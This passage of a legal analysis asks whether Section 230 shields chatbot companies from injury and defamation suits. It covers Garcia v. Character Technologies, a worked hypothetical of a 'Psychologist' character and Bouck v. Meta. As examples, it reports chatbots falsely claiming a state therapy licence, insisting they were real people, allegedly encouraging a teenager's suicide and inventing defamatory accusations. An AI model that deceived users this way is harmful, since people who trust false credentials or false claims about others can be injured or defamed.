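Character Technologies has an argument that OpenAI mostly lacks, because users make many of the characters on its app. According to Conway's summary of the amended complaint, a user creates a character by entering information such as a name, a description and a "definition", and can share it with others. That is more user input than the optional greeting that Garcia's lawyers stressed in the original complaint. In a September 2025 brief, her lawyers also said that Setzer had created characters that sent him harmful messages.

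Garcia replied that these characters still rely primarily on the company's programming and training data. Conway, who had to accept her allegations at that stage, described the degree of users' influence as uncertain. An improvising actor makes up the lines when someone in the audience shouts "doctor", but not when that person hands over a full script. A character's definition could be anywhere between the two, so a court would have to look at each character.

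### A worked example: the "Psychologist"

Suppose a user called Ana creates a character, labels it "Psychologist" and writes a greeting. Another user, Ben, asks the character whether it is qualified. The model replies that it has held a state licence for twelve years. Ben believes this, stops seeing his doctor and becomes seriously ill. He sues Character Technologies over the false claim.

The example is close to the Florida case. Garcia's lawyers pointed to characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and Setzer had used one that portrayed a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy).

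| Text | Who provided it | Is it what makes the reply unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| The label "Psychologist" | Ana | No, because it could simply describe a fictional role |
| The greeting, "What would you like to talk about?" | Ana | No |
| The question, "Are you qualified?" | Ben | No |
| The claim to have held a licence for twelve years | The company's model | Yes, because it is false and Ben relied on it |

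Section 230 would protect the company if Ben sued only over the label or the greeting. Goldman thinks labels like these are closer to gameplay than to the marketing of licensed services, so such a claim might fail anyway. But the model added the false statement about a licence. Ana never mentioned one, and Ben only asked a question. Under the material contribution test, the company therefore helped to develop what made the reply unlawful.

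A small change in the facts could reverse the result. If Ana had written in the definition, "Always say that you hold a state licence", the lie would be hers, and the model would have repeated it. The company would then have a good claim to immunity, much as Roommates.com did for its open comments box.

A name like "licensed CBT therapist" falls in between. Ana would have started the lie, but the model might have made it more convincing by inventing a licence number and a university. Ben would have to show that those details were what persuaded him. His case would be stronger if the company had offered "licensed therapist" on a menu of suggested roles, because Roommates.com lost immunity partly because of the menu answers it wrote.

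Ben would need to see the character's definition to tell which of these cases was his, and the company might resist handing it over. Garcia told senators that Character Technologies had kept her son's final messages from her by calling them trade secrets.

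## What have courts decided, and how do scholars judge it?

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company from a suit over a death or injury. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, the best-known in Bergman's cases, doesn't discuss the statute. The closest precedent is a March 2026 decision about Facebook advertisements for investment scams. Meta's AI tools had allegedly written parts of the advertisements.

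### What the *Garcia* order held

Conway's 49-page order of May 2025 in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), never mentions Section 230 or the Communications Decency Act. It deals with the arguments that the defendants actually made. Some accounts of *Garcia* wrongly say that she rejected Section 230 immunity.

Conway had to decide whether the app is a product. Florida law offered examples (a car, a water heater, a chair) but no definition. She noted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. But a Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, because the plaintiff blamed the app's design and not any idea in it. Garcia blamed both. She objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide, and also to the lack of age checks and reporting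 tools. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and let the product claims proceed as far as they concerned the design. That reasoning is generous to Garcia, since almost any harmful message is possible only because of how somebody built the app.

The defendants also argued that they owed Setzer no duty of care. Conway agreed that they had never had custody of him, which is the usual basis in Florida for a duty to prevent a suicide. But she found a duty under a broader rule that anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk must take precautions. On the facts alleged, releasing the app to the public had created such a risk.

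On speech, Conway asked how a character's output resembles media the First Amendment protects. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media but, in her view, had not explained the comparison. She drew on a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the choosing to an AI tool. Conway's refusal to call the output speech applied only "at this stage", so the defendants could raise the argument again later.

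The order also helps with the weakest part of Bergman's case, the claim against Google. Conway let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, on allegations that the underlying model began at Google and that Google supplied computing power the app could not run without. A component maker can be liable without writing any of the chatbot's replies, so this theory avoids the question whether Google was an author.

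Conway came closest to the first-party argument when she applied Florida's consumer protection law. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, and Conway accepted these statements by the chatbot as examples of deceptive conduct by the defendants. She didn't ask whether users might have supplied the statements, but nobody had raised the point, so this is only weak evidence of how she would have ruled on Section 230.

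The order does not bind other judges, and in it Judge Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The free speech group FIRE calls the order's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement ended the case before Conway could examine the evidence. Other judges may still find her reasoning on products and duty persuasive. The order carries no weight on Section 230 because nobody asked the court to rule on it.

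### Why there is still no ruling on chatbot injuries

In January 2026, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) called it an open question whether US courts would treat a generative model as the creator of its output or only its host. The question was still open for injury suits in early December. The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases have no reported Section 230 ruling, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families in those cases as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

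Other suits have raised different legal issues. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI asked a federal court in September to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow's response, as reported in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, concerned the First Amendment. In California, women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes that its Grok chatbot made of them. The only recent ruling in that case was on whether to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

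Courts will have more opportunities to rule on Section 230. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble the states' earlier ones against Meta. Section 230 can apply to a state's civil suit as it can to a family's.

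An appeals court may take years to weigh in after a trial judge rules. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services large and small will now have to fight long and costly cases. The title of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same complaint, that the law's main value to a small website was getting out of a lawsuit early. The decision helps Bergman's side, though it governs federal courts and his OpenAI cases are in state court. A company that loses on immunity and can't appeal right away has more reason to settle, and a settlement would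 again leave the question undecided.

### *Bouck v. Meta*: when the company's AI writes the lie

The closest thing to a test of the first-party argument is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, which Chief Judge Richard Seeborg decided in the Northern District of California on 24 March 2026. Some commentary, including an article by Baran, Kim and Halberstadter of the law firm Katten, places the case in the Central District, but Law360's *Bouck et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the Northern District and Seeborg.

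The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock. Scammers had drawn them in with Facebook and Instagram ads, some of which falsely showed the Wall Street analyst Savita Subramanian offering free tips. Meta sells advertisers a tool called Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to vary an ad's pictures and wording. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used it and two other Meta tools to produce at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

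Meta answered that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the fraudulent content. In his ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length, Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked the tool for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. Some of the resulting ads repeated the phrase, while others added promises the journalist had not written, such as an escape from "living paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". Section 230 would not protect the company if the plaintiffs could prove that Meta's AI had generated false statements in the scammers' actual ads.

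On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case about a similar scam, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs there complained only that Meta's algorithm spread the ads, and he held that Section 230 covers a neutral system for distributing what scammers write. He reached opposite results in the two cases depending on whether Meta's software had distributed the fraudulent ads or helped write them.

*Bouck* supports Bergman on the hardest part of his argument, which is that a prompt doesn't make the answer the user's own. His clients may have an easier case than the plaintiffs in *Bouck*, because the scammers there wanted a fraudulent ad and got help improving it, whereas Garcia's son did not ask a character to encourage his suicide. The delusion suits against OpenAI are closer to *Bouck*, because the model allegedly elaborated on an idea the user brought to it.

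Commentators mostly agree on what the ruling means but differ over whether it is right. Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests one reading, which is that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it copies from its index or from the user. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, writes in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that the court reached its conclusion "relatively easily" and that corporate boards should take notice.

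Baran and colleagues are more critical. They argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, so earlier rulings on neutral tools should protect it. They also say that Seeborg went further than he had to. He could have found that Meta materially contributed to the ads without calling it their creator. Under some laws, a creator can be directly liable without proof that it knew about the fraud. This second criticism has some merit, but it concerns liability after immunity is lost. The label doesn't affect Section 230 immunity itself, because partial responsibility for the ads is enough to lose it.

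On 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* altogether, because a federal statute bars state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by attributing the false statements to Meta, but that made their case a securities case. In July another judge in the same district applied Seeborg's reasoning to two similar suits. Goldman calls it a "switcheroo" when the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 then defeats the claim. Securities law won't affect Bergman's clients, but Conway's limit on suing over "ideas or expressions" could similarly defeat a family's claim if it relies too heavily on the chatbot's words.

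Seeborg is also the judge in the federal murder-suicide suit against OpenAI, so he may soon have to address the question directly. *Bouck* doesn't bind even him, but he would need a reason to treat ChatGPT's replies more leniently than Meta's ad copy.

### The defamation cases left Section 230 out

Congress had defamation claims most clearly in mind when it passed Section 230 in 1996, so a company that believed the law protected generated text might be expected to claim immunity in a defamation case.

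Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google and listed 22 outputs from its AI tools that he says falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Google moved to dismiss, arguing that he had not properly alleged damages, publication to anyone else, or "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In July 2026 a Delaware judge rejected all three arguments in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The opinion doesn't mention Section 230, and Google assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

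The ruling is a modest win for Starbuck, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Adams even accepted the AI's own statement that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google had pointed out that it was odd to believe the AI's statement when the whole complaint was that the AI made things up.

OpenAI won the earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025, apparently without Section 230. According to *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law because ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and because OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed that it had not been careless. Adams discussed *Walters* at length but found it of little help to Google because the Georgia judge had ruled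 after seeing the evidence.

Silence about Section 230 in two cases fits the view that AI companies see better ways to win, but it doesn't prove that the defence is bad. Google may have preferred not to risk an unfavourable precedent, and it can still plead immunity later.

In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers that had appeared in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Techdirt reports that the court held an overview to be Google's own content, partly because the AI had drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained. Germany has no Section 230, so the ruling is not a precedent for American courts, but its reasoning resembles Seeborg's.

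### Do the rulings on recommendation algorithms carry over?

American courts disagree about whether a platform is responsible for choosing which posts to show.

| Case | What the plaintiffs alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (Third Circuit, 2024) | TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died imitating it | Section 230 did not bar the claims, because the recommendations were TikTok's own speech |
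| *M.P. v. Meta* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Facebook's algorithm helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church | Section 230 barred the claims, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
| *Patterson v. Meta* (New York appeals court, 2025) | Several platforms' algorithms helped to radicalise the gunman in a racist shooting in Buffalo | Section 230 barred the claims, reversing the trial court |

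The plaintiffs in *Patterson* framed their case much as Bergman does. Manatt's *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies*, which describes the trial ruling, reports that they claimed strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn, and said the companies had designed their platforms for engagement at the expense of safety. The appeals court rejected this argument. It held that recommending posts is an editorial function, and warned that the opposite rule would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability for what their users say.

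That should worry Bergman more in his social media cases than in his chatbot cases. In *M.P.* and *Patterson*, somebody else had written the racist posts, so the platforms met the third part of the test relatively easily. The dispute was about whether arranging the posts counted as publishing. A chatbot company can't rely on that reasoning unless it identifies a third party who wrote the reply. The two cases would help a company mainly where its chatbot finds and displays other people's material.

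*Anderson* went the other way, treating a platform's selection of other people's videos as the platform's own speech. That step is contested, but Bergman doesn't need it because a chatbot's text is itself new. A court could therefore think *Anderson* was wrong and still rule against OpenAI. A chatbot company could even use part of the opinion. The court suggested in a footnote that TikTok might have looked more like a mere repository if the girl had searched for the video herself, and chatbot users do type requests.

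*Patterson* also gives some support to the First Amendment defence that Bergman's side already faces. The majority thought that if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead.

### Do the rulings draw a workable line?

Goldman thinks that Conway's distinction between an app's design and its expression makes no sense. He argues that design choices are part of what a developer expresses, so the First Amendment should cover them too, and that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without talking about what the app does. Goldman also thought that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the Constitution forbids the government from requiring them. He qualified this last point with "until we hear otherwise", and about five weeks after Conway's ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on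 pornographic websites. That decision removes the flat prohibition he relied on, though it doesn't settle the matter for chatbots.

His other objection is strongest for features that consist of words, such as a character's human mannerisms, and weaker for the lack of a tool to report abuse. It also makes Section 230 immunity hard to claim, because it treats the design as the developer's own expression, and the immunity covers only content from someone else.

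Goldman also rejects Conway's doubts about whether the output was speech. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and that she should have asked who was speaking. I agree that this would have been the better question, and whether Section 230 applies also depends on the answer.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, has long criticised Section 230 for almost the opposite reason. She thinks it encourages courts to treat whatever happens online as protected speech, because immunity ends a case before anyone has to show that speech is involved. In 2020 she and Danielle Citron proposed replacing the word "information" in Section 230(c)(1) with "speech". *Garcia* offers some support for her view. With no immunity defence to consider, Conway made the defendants explain why a model's output counts as speech, and she found their explanation inadequate.

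The law firm Quinn Emanuel says in its April 2026 newsletter that Section 230 is as strong as ever against claims about other people's content. But it says plaintiffs in chatbot cases are suing over design, safety features and foreseeable risk, and courts are judging those claims without discussing the statute. It expects such claims to pose a greater danger to AI developers than claims that would trigger immunity. The firm was reportedly among the defence lawyers in *Garcia*, so this assessment doesn't come from the plaintiffs' side.

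That description of the early cases is largely right, but it doesn't show that the theories would survive a Section 230 defence. Section 230 wasn't at issue in *Garcia*, partly because the defendants didn't raise it, and OpenAI has since pleaded it in *Raine*. The newsletter also says that Conway declined to resolve defences that depended on treating the defendants as publishers, which could suggest that she had been asked to rule on immunity. It leaves out *Bouck*, decided three weeks earlier, in which a judge applied Section 230 to generated text.

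### Bills in Congress

Congress could answer the question itself. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity from claims over conduct that "involves the use or provision" of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill went further than Bergman's argument, because a company could have lost its protection even where its chatbot accurately quoted someone else's article.

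The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design or failure to warn. That would settle the argument over products and services that Character Technologies raised in *Garcia*. Creating a federal claim would not by itself remove Section 230 immunity, because that immunity covers most federal civil claims as well as state ones. The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it too will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
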